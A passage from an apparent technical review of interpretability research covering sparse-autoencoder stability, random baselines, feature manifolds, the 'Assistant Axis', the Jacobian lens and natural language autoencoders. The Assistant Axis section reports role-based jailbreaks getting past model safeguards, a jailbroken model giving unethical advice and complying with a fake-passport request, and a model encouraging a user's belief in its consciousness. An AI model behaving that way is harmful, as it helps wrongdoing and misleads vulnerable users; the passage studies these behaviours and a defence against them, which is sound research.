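Gerasimov and colleagues tested this with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in random directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 in almost every run. The latents for the features in the plane reappeared only about 25 per cent of the time, but latents from different runs overlapped with that plane clearly more than chance would predict.

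In GPT-2, the main directions among one SAE's unstable latents accounted for much of the variation among another SAE's unstable latents. But the unstable latents spread over an effective 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for an equal number of stable ones. Any two subspaces that large overlap considerably, and a subspace of that size locates a state much less precisely than a plane would. Gerasimov and colleagues also say they haven't shown that every unstable latent arises this way.

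When the subspace recurs but the latent doesn't, researchers should report how much of the state lies in the subspace and leave out the latent's label. They can also build a more stable dictionary by pooling latents from several runs, removing near-duplicates and keeping the latents that recur most often. Gerasimov and colleagues found that, after brief further training, such dictionaries explained nearly as much variance as ordinary ones.

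### Dictionaries for an untrained model

If an interpretability method produces equally convincing results for a model with random weights, those results aren't evidence of anything the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They trained SAEs on the original models and on several randomised versions. In one, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and in another they kept the trained token vectors and randomised the rest. They also ran a control in which a token received a new random vector each time it appeared.

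A language model wrote labels for 100 latents from each SAE, based on example texts. It then used each label to judge whether the tokens marked in new examples were the ones where the latent was active. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and randomised models overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between the trained and randomised versions was larger for the smaller models.

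A randomised transformer can produce latents with accurate labels because it still gives the same word a similar vector each time. A latent that responds only to "dose" will get the label "the word 'dose'", and this label will predict its activity well. But the label describes the input text, and a model can produce such a latent without any training.

The latents themselves did differ. In the randomised models, they mostly responded to one token or a few. In the trained models, they responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, which we would expect if the models were computing more abstract features. Heap and colleagues show that a good label score can't distinguish a learned feature from a repeated word, but not that labels for trained models are false.

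Stability is better than label scores at distinguishing a trained model from a random one. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although many labels still scored highly.

A dictionary's latents also seem to depend on the structure of the trained model they come from. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) compared latents' weights with the models' token vectors. In Llama-3.1-8B, which uses separate tables of vectors for reading and predicting tokens, latents tended to match input tokens in early layers and output tokens in late layers. In the Gemma 2 models, which use one table for both, matches were common in early and late layers and rarer in between. These patterns don't show that each latent is one of the model's features.

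### Dictionaries with nearly random directions

Researchers can also randomise the dictionary instead of the model. Korznikov and colleagues trained ordinary SAEs and three restricted versions on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents in each. In the first restricted version, they fixed the directions at random values and trained only the encoder. In the second, they let each direction move but kept its cosine similarity with its random starting direction at 0.8 or above. In the third, they fixed the encoder weights at random values and trained the directions and the activation thresholds.

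The results below are for one common type of SAE with about 160 latents active per token. "Concept detection" is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the single most useful latent, where guessing scores 0.5. "Editing" measures how well changing latents alters one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others.

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Concept detection | Editing |
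|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single random baseline matched the trained SAEs on everything, although Korznikov and colleagues summarise these results as the baselines matching trained SAEs. The close match on detection comes from the dictionary with fixed directions, and the close match on editing comes from the one whose directions could move slightly. Across two models and three layers, the trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and were significantly better in 21 of 30 on detection and 20 of 30 on editing.

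The cosine limit of 0.8 is also fairly loose. It lets training turn a direction by up to 37 degrees, which can add a new component up to 0.6 times the direction's length. But this freedom doesn't explain most of the scores. With a limit of 0.95, the new component can be at most about 0.31 times the length, yet detection fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and editing from 0.73 to 0.68.

Freedom to train the encoder matters more than freedom to train the directions, because label scores and concept detection depend on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. In the two versions with restricted directions, the encoder could still learn useful patterns of activity. This makes it less surprising that labels for the version with slightly movable directions scored 0.88, against 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. When the encoder was random, only about 30 per cent of the latents had labels that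 scored above 0.7.

Some of the success at detection may come from the size of the dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of latents, at least one is likely to track a concept by chance. They present their results as a criticism of current evaluations, not a rejection of SAEs. A score of 0.72 is weak evidence for a learned feature when a partly random dictionary can score 0.69, but the results don't show that trained latents are random.

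The rarity of some features only partly explains why trained SAEs missed most of the features in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial test. When all the features were equally common, one type of SAE still matched only three of the 3,200, while a TopK SAE matched nearly all of them. The TopK SAE's advantage didn't carry over to Gemma-2-2B, where restricted TopK dictionaries also came close to fully trained ones.

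### Comparisons with simple baselines

A latent may correspond to a real feature but detect it poorly. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) reviews two large comparisons from 2025. In one, Kantamneni and colleagues assembled 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. For each task, they trained one classifier on Gemma-2-9B's activations and another on the latents of an SAE for the same model. The classifiers trained on latents didn't do better, even when examples were scarce, unbalanced or partly mislabelled.

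AxBench, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, tested how well different methods detect 500 concepts, using artificial texts that did or didn't contain each one. Four simpler methods detected the concepts better than the SAE. One was logistic regression, which learns a weighted sum of the activations, and another was asking a language model whether the concept was present. In a separate test of adding a concept to the model's answers, prompting and fine-tuning also beat the SAE.

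The detection result makes sense because an SAE computes its latents from the activations, so it can't add information about the concept. At best, it can arrange that information more conveniently. After these results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give SAE research a lower priority.

Peng and colleagues reply that both comparisons start from a concept someone has already chosen. They argue that SAEs are more useful when nobody knows which concepts to look for. To find out why some news headlines attract more clicks, for example, a researcher can use an SAE to produce thousands of candidate concepts and see which predict clicks. Logistic regression can't identify surprise as a concept unless someone first labels headlines for surprise.

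This defence applies well to explaining an output, since the researcher usually doesn't know in advance which features influenced it. An SAE might lead the researcher to consider "legal liability" as a factor in the painkiller refusal when they had thought only of medical risk. But in the headline study, the researcher can check the finding without the SAE, by testing on new data whether surprising headlines get more clicks. A claim about the model's internal state needs a similar independent check. The researcher can label new texts for "legal liability", train a classifier on the model's activations for those texts, and see whether the classifier also detects it in the refusal. Agreement would support the claim that the state contains the information, but not that the model used it.

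### Checks for a latent in an explanation

Before using a latent to explain an output, researchers should make four checks:

- **Several seeds.** Train at least five SAEs that differ only in their starting weights, and report how often the latent reappears. A latent that reappears in half of all runs has only a 6 per cent chance of turning up in all four of the others.
- **A random-model control.** Train the same kind of SAE on a version of the model with random weights, and label its latents in the same way. If it has a latent with the same label and a similar score, the label probably describes the input text and not something the model learned.
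- **A simple baseline.** Label some texts for the concept, and compare the latent with a classifier trained directly on the activations. If the two disagree about the state in question, the explanation shouldn't rely on the latent alone.
- **A search for missed cases.** Collect texts that fit the label without using the latent to find them, and look for ones where it is inactive. If it is active on all of 300 randomly chosen texts, it probably misses fewer than 1 per cent of such cases. The texts should cover many different words, because absorption can affect a single word and leave the rest alone.

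## Locating states that form curves and broad zones

A latent can pass all four checks and still represent only part of a larger feature. In several language models, the days of the week lie on a circle, which an SAE splits among separate latents. Other states, such as a character the model is playing, are hard to assign to any one token.

### Features that need more than one dimension

Some groups of dimensions are just combinations of simpler features. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* counts a feature as truly multi-dimensional only if no rotation splits it into parts that vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or into parts that are never active together, as with a separate direction for each breed of dog. A circle can't be split either way. Its coordinates depend on each other however the axes are rotated. On a circle of radius 1, for example,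 a point whose first coordinate is 1 must have a second coordinate of 0, but if the first is 0, the second is 1 or −1. The circle also has no simpler part to separate out, because that part would have to lie on a straight line, and no line contains more than two of the circle's points.

The researchers used SAEs to find such features. They grouped latents that pointed in similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and looked at the shapes that appeared. In GPT-2, one group put the days of the week in order around a circle, another did the same for months, and a third for the years of the twentieth century. Out of 1,000 groups, these three ranked 9th, 15th and 28th on a score for resisting such splits. The search found few other interpretable shapes, and it is unclear whether the models have few of them or the method misses them.

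To find out whether models use the circles, the researchers gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B 49 problems such as "Two days from Monday is", and then edited the state at the word "Monday":

1. They kept the five directions along which the states at this word varied most across the problems.
2. They fitted a linear map from these directions to a circle, with day k at the point (cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7).
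3. They replaced the state's point on the circle with the point for another day, and set the rest of the vector to its average over all the problems.
4. They measured how far the model's scores shifted from the old answer to the answer for the new day.

In early layers, this edit shifted the scores almost as much as replacing the entire vector with one from a problem about the new day. Everything outside the circle was at its average, so the circle alone carried enough information about the starting day. This result doesn't show that the model adds two days by moving two steps around the circle. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites work by Feucht and colleagues in which a model arranged a cyclic concept in a circle but didn't use the circle to calculate.

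A model can also have a circle without being able to do the task. GPT-2 solved 8 of the 49 weekday problems, and guessing would solve about 7. Llama solved 29 and Mistral solved 31.

### Between Monday and Tuesday

A circle drawn through the seven points for the days of the week also passes through places where nobody has recorded a state. A point halfway between Monday and Tuesday might mean midnight, uncertainty about the day, or nothing. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* found that in Mistral 7B, "very late on Monday" lay slightly towards Tuesday and "very early on Monday" slightly towards Sunday, which suggested that the circle represents continuous time.

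Gupta and colleagues tested this mainly in Llama-3.1-8B and concluded that the circle is better described as seven separate states. When they moved the state around the circle in equal steps at layer 2, the output hardly changed near each weekday and changed quickly in between. The output changed more smoothly when they moved the state at layer 28, near the end of the model, probably because few layers remained to sharpen the differences.

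Clock times moved the state by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", moved the state about as far as clock times did. In sentences that end just before an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the state halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by about a minute at most. Moving it equally far in a direction outside the circle, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed the prediction by one to two hours. So the model represents the time of day at this token almost entirely outside the weekday circle.

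If a sentence left the day uncertain, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the states moved towards the centre of the circle but stayed in line with one of the two days, so they didn't fill the gaps between days either. When the sentence favoured neither day, the states were 21 to 27 per cent closer to the centre than when it named one day with certainty.

In ordinary web text, the states for any one weekday were scattered by about 0.65 of the circle's radius, not much less than the 0.90 between neighbouring days, so a Monday state could easily appear near Tuesday on a plot. Most of this scatter came from the preceding text, which shifts all seven days together. When Gupta and colleagues put each of the other six weekdays into the same passage and subtracted the average of the seven states, the scatter fell to 0.23. Someone placing a single state on the circle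 can use the same swap to compare it with its alternatives in the same text rather than with a general average.

Weekdays are an easy case for separate states, since there are only seven and each has its own token. Gupta and colleagues also found that the scores for weekday tokens account for much, but not all, of the step pattern. The result may not hold for quantities with many closely spaced values.

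### A curve for counting characters

One such quantity is the number of characters on a line. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens without their lengths, so it must compute how many characters are already on the line. The team found ten latents that each respond to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55, with about two active at a time. They also averaged the residual stream after the early layers for each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a winding curve, and six dimensions captured 95 per cent of the variation among them. Researchers call such a curve or surface a feature manifold.

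A simpler test, predicting the count from a weighted sum of the activations, would have missed the curve. It gives an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect, even though the model doesn't represent the count along a single direction. A spiral staircase similarly rises steadily in one direction while turning in two others, so a person's height predicts their position on it very well but leaves out most of its shape.

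The extra dimensions help the model tell counts apart. If 150 counts were evenly spaced along one direction, either neighbouring counts would be too close to distinguish or the largest would need very large vectors. A curve also makes it easy to detect that one number is slightly smaller than another. Suppose the current count is at angle θ on a circle and the line width is at angle φ. If an attention head turns the count by a fixed angle δ before multiplying the two vectors, the result is cos(θ + δ − φ), which is highest when the count is exactly δ short of the width. If the count and the width each lay along a single direction, the result would be the count times the width, which has no peak near the end of the line. Gurnee and colleagues found several heads that turn the curve in this way, with different offsets that together give a precise estimate of the characters remaining.

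In the team's main example, lines were 50 characters wide, the current line had 42, and the next word needed ten with its space and full stop, so the model correctly predicted a line break. They could change whether the model broke the line by replacing the six-dimensional part of its state with the average for a different character count. Deleting that part substantially harmed the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break.

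"The state was at about 42 on the character-count curve" is a good explanation by location because it is short and Gurnee and colleagues tested it. The same explanation in latents needs several partly active entries for the count, several for the line width and several for the characters remaining. They call this extra length a "complexity tax". But they needed the latents to find the curve. They first tried to predict quantities from the activations without looking at latents, and made little progress because they didn't know which quantities to look for.

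T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* looked for the same structure in open models and again found latents that peak at particular positions in the line, but the automatic labels often missed their role in counting. A reader couldn't tell from a list of such labels that the latents represent the same quantity.

### How a dictionary covers a circle

The number of latents a dictionary uses for a circle depends on how it trades accuracy against sparsity. Four latents pointing up, down, left and right can rebuild every point exactly if two can be active at once. If only one can be active, the dictionary needs latents in many directions to cover the circle.

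Suppose n latents point in evenly spaced directions, and a state lies at an angle t from the nearest one. The best strength for that latent is cos t, which leaves an error of length sin t. The angle t is at most half the gap between neighbouring latents, or π/n, so the largest squared error is sin²(π/n).

| Latents | Angle between neighbours | Worst squared error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
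| 10 | 36° | 9.5% | 3.2% |
| 20 | 18° | 2.4% | 0.8% |
| 100 | 3.6° | 0.1% | 0.03% |

Doubling the number of latents cuts the error to about a quarter, so a larger dictionary can always reduce the error further by adding more. The list can grow from ten latents to a hundred even though the concept is still one circle. With ten latents, a single active latent also locates the state only to within 18 degrees on either side.

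Latents that cover a circle aren't available for rarer features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out when this becomes a serious problem. They assumed that the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), and that the error on a manifold covered by n latents is proportional to n^−β. If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to the size of the dictionary, N. If β is smaller, the number grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, for example, making the dictionary ten times as large would yield only about 6.3 times as many features.

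In one simulation, only the most common feature was a manifold, with β well below α. A dictionary of 100 million latents captured just 3 million features, so about 97 per cent of its latents went to that one manifold.

A plain circle is unlikely to do this, because its error falls roughly as 1/n², which makes β about 2. By the same reasoning, β is about 2/D for a manifold with D dimensions, so if α is 0.5, only manifolds with more than four dimensions would take over the dictionary. This is a rough guide, since SAE training also penalises active latents and nobody knows α for a real model.

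Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs have the problem, but two findings are reassuring. When the points of an artificial manifold also varied in their distance from the centre, the SAEs soon stopped gaining from extra latents, and the points on GPT-2's weekday circle vary in this way. Gurnee and colleagues found that dictionaries of different sizes covered the character-count curve with very similar latents, although some latents split according to line width. Neither finding covers manifolds with many dimensions, which are the most likely to cause the problem and the hardest to recognise in a plot.

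### The Assistant Axis

A position on a curve can change with every token, but a mode such as role-play lasts much longer. Lu and colleagues mapped such modes in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B:

1. They drew up 275 roles, such as gamer, oracle and hive, and wrote five instructions for playing each one.
2. Each model answered the same 240 questions under every instruction, which gave 1,200 answers per role. It also answered them as itself.
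3. Another language model judged how fully each answer played the role, and the team discarded answers that didn't play it.
4. For each role, they averaged the middle-layer residual stream over every token of the remaining answers. Roles that a model sometimes played fully and sometimes only partly could get two averages.
5. They ran PCA on these averages to find the main ways in which the roles differed.

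The first component was nearly the same in all three models. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at one end, and bards, ghosts and other fantastical characters were at the other. The models' default assistant character was almost at the evaluators' end, but near the middle of the other main components. Lu and colleagues therefore defined an "Assistant Axis" as the average state of the default assistant minus the average state across the roles the models fully played. A state's reading is its projection onto this axis.

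To see what moves a model along the axis, the researchers had other AI models play users in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The target models stayed near their default position during coding and writing help, but moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. Requests for checklists or technical explanations kept the readings high, while emotional disclosures and demands that the model reflect on its nature lowered them. The user's latest message predicted the next reading fairly well (R² of 0.53 to 0.77) but predicted little of the change since the previous answer (R² of 0.10). The position therefore seems to depend more on the current message than on a slow build-up, although users' messages also change during a conversation.

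The team then held the models in place by "activation capping", which edits a state h only when its reading falls below a threshold τ:

h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, scaled to length 1. If τ is 5 and the reading is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v and brings the reading up to 5. If the reading is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. They applied this at 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen and 16 of the 80 in Llama.

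Role-based jailbreaks are prompts that get around a model's safeguards by giving it a character to play. Capping reduced harmful answers to these prompts by nearly 60 per cent without lowering the models' overall scores on four tests of ability. The jailbreaks succeeded 65 to 89 per cent of the time without capping, so many would still work with it. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and threshold using the same tests, which may make the result look slightly better than it would on new ones.

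In one replayed conversation, a simulated user became convinced that Qwen was conscious and mentioned that relatives were worried. The ordinary model encouraged the belief, while the capped model responded more cautiously. The axis therefore has some effect on behaviour, which a pattern in a PCA plot alone wouldn't show.

### What a reading explains about one answer

If the model that declined to give a painkiller dose had a reading close to its default, that would count against the idea that it was playing an unusual character. But it wouldn't explain the refusal, because the model has much the same reading when it answers ordinary medical questions.

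In one of Lu and colleagues' conversations, Qwen's reading did not determine whether it would comply with a harmful request. A jailbreak made Qwen play a broker of insider information, and it gave unethical advice. Ordinary how-to questions then brought its reading back to the default range. When the user next asked about getting a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the reruns and complied in the others.

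Over many conversations, the model's reading on the axis in one turn had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful answers in the next, so it accounts for roughly 15 to 27 per cent of the variation in that rate. Part of the remaining variation depends on which character the model is playing. An axis measures distance in only one direction, so very different characters can have the same reading. "Angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers.

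The Assistant Axis also leaves out most of the state. In ordinary chats, all the components of the role map together explained 19 to 34 per cent of the variance in the activations, and the axis is just one direction among them. Lu and colleagues think the rest mostly concerns the content and grammar of the answer. For the painkiller refusal, that would include the drug, the dose and the question.

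The timing of the reading also matters, because an average over the answer's tokens partly reflects words the model has already written. A cautious reading may therefore be a result of the refusal. To explain why the answer began with a refusal, a researcher needs a reading from before its first word. A reading at that point well below the range for similar questions would be much more informative than a normal one.

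### Whether features form a dictionary at all

A dictionary of features can still cover curves and zones if its entries include small subspaces as well as single directions. Some interpretability researchers accept that models represent many things as directions, but doubt that any single list of features, even one that includes subspaces, describes everything a model does with its activations.

Their first argument is that different parts of a model can read the same vector in different units. Suppose a model represents animals by two perpendicular attributes of length 1, size and furriness, and its vector for "bear" is 0.8 × size + 0.6 × furriness. One part of the model stores facts about bears and reads the vector along the "bear" direction, where the strength is 1. Another deals with allergies and reads only furriness, where the strength is 0.6. Both "bear" and "furriness" are features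 that the model uses. But if a dictionary lists all three features at the strengths that the model reads, they add up to

bear + 0.8 × size + 0.6 × furriness = 1.6 × size + 1.2 × furriness

which is twice the actual vector. Halving every strength fixes the sum, but the strengths no longer match what the model's parts respond to.

A realistic version might have a thousand animals and fifty attributes. A simple fact about bears would then involve up to fifty entries in a dictionary of attributes, while the allergy rule would involve the entry for every furry animal in a dictionary of animals. Both dictionaries can reconstruct the vectors, but each makes some of the model's computations look far more complicated than they are.

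A model may also act on something that it doesn't represent anywhere as a feature. A chess program can choose a move because a search through thousands of positions favours it. The program stores the choice but may not store the reason in any single place. Similarly, an output may result from many small learned habits that never combine into one feature with a name. Some features may have no meaning outside the computation, like a variable that counts the steps in a loop. Examples of texts that activate such a feature wouldn't reveal what it does.

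The best reply to the first argument is that the attributes are the real units in the example and "bear" is shorthand for a combination of them, because the model can't represent a bear without its size and furriness. If so, a dictionary of attributes is complete, which answers the arithmetic. But the explanation of a fact about bears is no shorter, so a researcher would still want "bear" as a unit when the relevant part of the model reads the "bear" direction.

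But explaining one output doesn't require a single dictionary for the whole model. Gurnee and colleagues described the same character count with ten latents and with a curve, and used whichever made each step clearer. A researcher can do the same with the painkiller refusal by finding which part of the model produced it and describing the state in the units that part takes as input. If "risk of harm" is one of those units, it can be part of the explanation even if no complete list of features exists.

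The objection weakens claims about what is absent more. Someone who finds no entry for "legal liability" in a whole dictionary of features can't conclude that the concept played no part, because the model may represent it in other units or spread it over many small effects. The argument about reasons that are never stored also has a limit, because a language model's choice of next token has to appear in its final vector, and whatever one layer passes to the next has to appear in the residual stream. Researchers can therefore expect to find the intermediate results that the model passes on, but not always a separate feature for each reason behind them.

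## Translating an internal state into words

Researchers have to build, label and check a dictionary before it can explain any output. Someone with one recorded vector may prefer to turn it into words directly. A Jacobian lens lists the words that the vector tends to make the model say, immediately or later. A natural language autoencoder uses a copy of the model to write a short description of the vector. Researchers at Anthropic published both methods in 2026.

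### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

The logit lens, an older method, takes a vector from an earlier layer and applies the model's last steps to it, skipping the layers in between. It normalises the vector and multiplies it by W, the matrix that gives the tokens' scores. This works fairly well in late layers, because few layers remain to add to the residual stream.

In earlier layers the logit lens can give the wrong word, because later layers may turn one direction into another. Suppose a toy model has two dimensions and two tokens. The score for "dose" is the first coordinate of the final vector, and the score for "river" is the second. For a middle-layer vector of (1, 0.2), the logit lens gives "dose". But if the later layers swap the two coordinates, the final vector is (0.2, 1) and the model outputs "river".

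The Jacobian lens corrects for what the later layers usually do. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, build it in three steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt, and choose a layer ℓ and a token position t.
2. Calculate how a tiny change in each coordinate of the vector there would change each coordinate of the final-layer vector, at the same position or a later one, t′. The result is a square table of slopes, called a Jacobian matrix.
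3. Average these tables over many positions and 1,000 prompts:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), over all prompts, all t and all t′ ≥ t

To read a vector h from layer ℓ, they use J(ℓ) in place of all the remaining layers:

lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J(ℓ) h))

The logit lens is the special case where J(ℓ) leaves h unchanged. In the toy model, J(ℓ) would swap the coordinates, so the Jacobian lens would correctly output "river".

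The averaging removes effects that depend on one context, so the lens links a direction to a word only if the direction promotes that word across many contexts. Suppose a small push along some direction raises the score for "dose" in one prompt and lowers it by the same amount in another. These effects cancel, so the lens doesn't link the direction to "dose".

Later positions matter because a model often retrieves information before using it. Nanda's invited commentary, published by Anthropic in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), gives the example of "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The model already retrieves "basketball" at the token "Jordan", even though "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word. The logit lens decodes the internal state only as a prediction of the next word. Nanda notes that versions of the Jacobian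 lens restricted to a single position scored only slightly better than the logit lens.

Another alternative, the tuned lens, is trained to predict the model's final output from a middle-layer vector. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) found that it tends to show the final answer instead of the intermediate steps a researcher wants to see. The Jacobian lens does show these steps. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it shows "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the Jacobian lens showed 21, then 42 about eight layers later (with layer depth scaled from 0 to 100), and 49 only in the last few layers.

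The lens also needs few parameters and little data. For a model as wide as Qwen3-32B, J(ℓ) has 5,120², or about 26 million, numbers per layer, roughly 1/400 of the number of weights in a million-latent SAE. According to Nanda, fitting the lens on ten prompts works almost as well as using 1,000.

### The J-space

Each token has its own direction at each layer, given by its row of the matrix W × J(ℓ). Qwen3-32B would have 151,669 of these directions in 5,120 dimensions, so there would be many ways to write the same state as a combination of them. To choose one, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) assume that strengths are never negative and that few directions are active, the same assumption that solved the three-feature example.

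The J-space is the set of points that can be written as a sum of at most k token directions, each scaled by a non-negative strength, where k is usually 25 or less. A state's J-space component is the nearest point in this set. The J-space consists of an enormous number of thin cones, one for each choice of k tokens, rather than a single region of latent space.

In the layers where the lens works, the median state had about 25 active token directions. Together they explained at most 10 per cent of the variance beyond what the same number of random directions explained. Removing a component that explains 10 per cent of the variance leaves a remainder about 95 per cent as long as the centred activation. A list of lens words therefore describes a small part of the state, even when every word is right.

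The 25 directions don't correspond to 25 separate ideas. After Claude had read only the word "shark", the readout also contained "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". When the model read lists of unrelated words, the readout at any comma contained only about six of the words read so far, and only one or two at any single layer. Dehaene and Naccache, the neuroscientists who wrote another of the commentaries, suggest treating the contents as a single "state of mind" or context. For the painkiller refusal, "overdose" in a readout might mean that the model had considered an overdose, or only that the word is closely related to "painkiller".

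### What the lens misses

Readouts from roughly the first third of the model are noisy and mostly meaningless. Between about 38 and 92 per cent of the way through, they show intermediate ideas, and after that they show the next token. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think about citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the middle layers showed "orange", but the last layers showed "edly", the rest of the word.

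The poor early readouts could mean that the lens fails in those layers or that the layers have nothing ready to put into words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) blended the starting vectors of two country names in varying proportions and tracked the resulting state through the layers. In early layers, the state changed smoothly with the blend. From about 38 per cent of the way through the model, it stayed close to one country as the blend changed, then switched sharply to the other. They measured this without the lens, so the boundary isn't just an artefact of the lens. The early layers still contain information, such as the blend, that the lens doesn't turn into useful words.

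The lens can also show only concepts that are single tokens. Butlin and colleagues note in their commentary that "sheepdog" may have no token of its own, while "Dog", "DOG" and "chien" may each have one. Its readouts therefore depend partly on how the model's designers split up text. The vocabulary of Qwen 3.6 27B, for example, includes single Chinese tokens for phrases such as "what does it mean", and Nanda found these tokens in readouts after ambiguous sentences, crossword clues and lines of poetry. He suspects that English-language models represent something similar but that the lens can't show it because no single English token expresses it.

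*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) proposes a method for getting around this limit. The method generates candidate phrases from the source text and a clue about the first token, computes a direction for each phrase, and ranks the directions by comparing them with the state. Because the candidates come partly from the text, the list could look sensible even if it reflected only the text. To check for this, the method keeps the candidates fixed, substitutes a different state and tests whether the ranking changes.

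A concept can be missing from the readout even when the model is using it. For example, Claude uses a character count to place line breaks. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) found almost no numbers in the readout when the model was only continuing a passage with line breaks, but numbers appeared when they asked the model for the count.

A word in a readout of the model's internal state is only a possible explanation of its output. The word "Spanish" appeared in readouts about as often when the model was continuing a Spanish passage as when it was naming the language. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" in the state changed the model's answer about the language, but the model still continued the passage in Spanish.

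### What the model can do without the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues (2026) tested which abilities depend on the J-space by suppressing its strongest contents in Claude Sonnet 4.5. At each token, across a band of layers, they removed the state's components along the ten most active token directions. They kept the components for any tokens already among the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the model could still output them.

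In tests on 14 tasks, even the heaviest suppression hardly affected the model's performance at answering multiple-choice knowledge questions, finding an answer in a passage, picking the odd one out, or judging sentiment and grammar. The model did much worse at analogies, summaries, translation, trivia, sonnets, simple ciphers and questions that needed two steps of factual recall. On all of these it scored well below Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Accuracy on the two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Performance on maths problems fell much less when the model could write out its working, presumably because the written steps stored the intermediate results.

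Some of the damage to longer answers may have a simpler cause. The lens directions promote words at the next position and at later ones, so removing them could take away words that a translation or sonnet needs a few tokens later. This explanation is less likely for the two-step questions because their answers are short.

The "global workspace" label for the J-space comes from a theory of consciousness in which a small amount of information becomes available to many mental processes at once. Butlin and colleagues accept that some of the model's representations have a special role but aren't convinced that they form a unified system. The lens selects directions with broad effects on the output, so it would tend to find influential ones even if they worked through separate mechanisms. Dehaene and Naccache noted that an early draft hadn't shown the sudden, all-or-none entry into the workspace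 that their theory predicts, and they regard the later blending experiment as a partial answer. They add that a transformer has no equivalent of the brain's recurrent loops within a single pass. Explaining one output doesn't require the comparison with consciousness, but it does require identifying the mechanism that used the word in the readout.

In a replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, Nanda's team reproduced the findings on multilingual prompts and typing errors, and got weaker versions of several others. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed. Nanda thinks this could be because of mistakes in the replication or because the model is less capable. He expects the lens to miss important things and produce many false positives, and he recommends it mainly for generating hypotheses. That recommendation seems right, since the clearest readouts come from large Claude models whose weights outsiders can't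 inspect.

### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) works like a sparse autoencoder with a paragraph of text in place of the list of latents. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model under study:

- The **verbalizer** receives a prompt that asks for a description of a vector. The prompt contains a placeholder token, and the researchers replace that token's starting vector with the recorded activation, suitably rescaled. The verbalizer then writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
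- The **reconstructor** is a copy of the model that stops at the layer the activation came from. It processes the description, and a learned linear map, plus an offset, turns its last vector into an estimate of the original activation.

Training reduces the loss

L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

where h is the activation, scaled to length 1, z is the verbalizer's description of it, and R(z) is the reconstructor's estimate. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer's output is a sequence of separate words, which can't change by tiny amounts, so it learns by reinforcement. For the open models, the researchers sampled several descriptions of each activation and rewarded those with lower errors. If three descriptions give errors of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, training makes the last more likely and the first less likely.

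Plain copies of the model didn't work, because the verbalizer wrote nonsense when it received a middle-layer vector in place of a token. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave both copies preliminary training. They cut texts off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at each cut. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries.

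After the warm start, the fraction of variance explained was about 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. For the open model Gemma 3 27B, going from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Even at 0.6 to 0.8, the unexplained remainder is 45 to 63 per cent as long as the centred activation.

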